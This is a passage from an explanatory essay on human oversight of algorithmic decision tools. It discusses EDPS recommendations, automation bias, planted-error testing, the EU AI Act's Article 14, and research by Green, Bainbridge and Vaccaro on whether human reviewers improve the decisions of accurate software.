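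Participation can reveal a disagreement without settling it. If claimants want equal inspections and taxpayers want the most fraud found, the agency or a legislature still has to choose.

Once the aim is clear, developers can write down where the system may be used. A notice that the tumour-cell program is only for slides from certain scanners helps only if the pathologist remembers it when using the program. EDPS argues that the software should also enforce a system's limits, because awareness of them is not enough. The tumour-cell program could, for instance, give no percentage for a slide from an unlisted scanner.

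Sometimes the right decision is not to build the system. The EDPS gives the example of emotion recognition in recruitment, which it says organisations should reject outright instead of relying on a recruiter to correct its errors. If a system's purpose is unacceptable, making its users more careful doesn't solve the problem, because it would only help the system achieve that purpose.

### Time, blame and planted errors

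An organisation that expects staff to check advice has to give them time to do it. Suppose a benefits officer has 70 cases in a seven-hour day, or six minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check at most 21 cases. The other 49 recommendations will go through unchecked, however conscientious she is.

Staff also need to be able to disagree with the software safely. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with benefit claims, management set targets for the number of debt notices. Many employees issued notices without reviewing them properly.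 The EDPS describes both cases as failures of oversight, but the evidence does not show that staff in either case trusted the software.

Removing the extra penalty for a mistaken override can reverse a person's incentives. The judge in the earlier example lost 5 points for a mistake if she had overruled the tool but only 1 if she had followed it, so she gained by following a tool less accurate than herself. If she lost 5 points either way, following the tool would earn her an average of 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 3.80 points, compared with 4.20 for her own decision. She would then do better to decide for herself, unless the effort of doing so outweighed the 0.40-point gain.

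An employer can plant errors to find out whether staff catch them. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows the screener whether she found them. An agency could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, as long as it intercepts the resulting decisions before they affect real claimants.

Planted errors measure over-reliance better than agreement rates do. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean that the officers accepted them blindly or that the system was usually right. If auditors planted errors, they would know which recommendations were wrong, but they would need to plant a fair number. If an officer accepts 2 of 10 planted errors, her true acceptance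 rate could plausibly lie between 3% and 56%. If she accepts 10 of 50, the range narrows to between 10% and 34%.

Planting errors also gives people more reason to check. Suppose a check takes the pathologist 0.5 units of effort. When the tumour-cell program is right on 99% of slides, the check is worth only 0.1 units to her. If the laboratory plants a wrong percentage on 5% of slides, about 6% of the answers she sees are wrong. If missing a planted error is as bad for her as missing a real one, a check is then worth about 0.6 units, which is more than the effort it takes.

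This takes laboratory time. Checking 100 slides requires 50 units of effort and finds about one real error. The effort is not worthwhile if only the error's importance to the pathologist (10 units) is counted, but it is if the error does 100 units of harm to the patient.

EDPS also recommends a "four-eyes" rule, under which a second person reviews important decisions. The second person may be less careful because someone else has also judged the case, and Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals at catching the aid's failures. EDPS describes a version in which two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. That should help, but both may still make the same mistake if they see the same misleading advice.

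### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

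These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The date for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Awareness alone is a weak remedy, as Skitka's student participants showed. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply a warning, a manual and an override button without anyone measuring whether the oversight works.

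The EDPS paper does not interpret the law, and its recommendations go further. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), it sets four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers lacked the freedom to overrule, and Robodebt's targets undermined the fourth condition. EDPS also proposes common standards for measuring how well oversight works, and that organisations treat a system as if it made the decisions by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

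US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in its guidance on clinical decision support software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the tumour-cell program would count as a device. The test gives developers a reason to make advice easier to check. But it requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for the advice, and a doctor who is short of time may not do so.

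### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking that such policies expect of them. He says the policies then legitimise faulty systems, because having a reviewer reassures the public and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) shares this worry and also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect staff to catch its errors.

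The problem is older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task".

Later research on automation in aircraft, cars and factories suggests that people are least able to control a system that is very good but not good enough to run unsupervised, because they have little reason to stay alert. By this argument, an organisation making high-stakes decisions has three workable options. It can use a plainly imperfect tool as one source of information among several. It can divide the job so that people and software each do what they do best. Or it can wait until the software is clearly better than an expert, when accepting its output uncritically would do little harm.

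With software that accurate, human review can do harm. Suppose a program is right on 99 of 100 slides, and a reviewer catches its one mistake but wrongly changes 2% of its right answers. She corrects one error and introduces about two. The third option is difficult because a program can be better than experts on average but much worse on some cases, as the tumour-cell program is on slides from other laboratories. An organisation would have to establish that the software is better for each important group of cases before it stopped reviewing them.

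*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two would have done alone. Pairs lost accuracy mainly on decision tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. They tended to gain when the person alone outperformed the AI, and to lose when the AI alone outperformed the person.

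On average, the pairs in the meta-analysis outperformed people working alone, so that result does not mean that people would be better off without AI. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 86%, the pair counts as a failure in this comparison, although the doctor has improved. The loss compared with the better partner isn't a measure of automation bias either, since a person can lower a good AI's accuracy by rejecting its right answers. The comparison is also about average performance, and a court or benefits office may want a person involved for other reasons, such as giving a claimant someone to argue with.

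Allegheny County's screeners partly corrected wrong scores when they had information that the tool lacked, which is evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. Green's objection is more convincing where reviewers have no such information, as with the Dutch officials who could not find out why the risk model had selected a family.

EDPS describes Laux's (2023) proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing institutions on the assumption that reviewers will fail. Organisations would have to justify a system in writing, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's powers, publish tests of how well the oversight works, and answer to the courts. EDPS adds that this may not work if the organisation's own norms are biased. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals were no more inclined to follow a fair system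 than a discriminatory one.

EDPS also favours public evaluation and approval before an agency uses a controversial system. That process could require the agency to show, using planted errors and a comparison group, that its reviewers improve decisions. If they don't, the agency could not cite them as a safeguard and would have to justify the software by its own accuracy and purpose.
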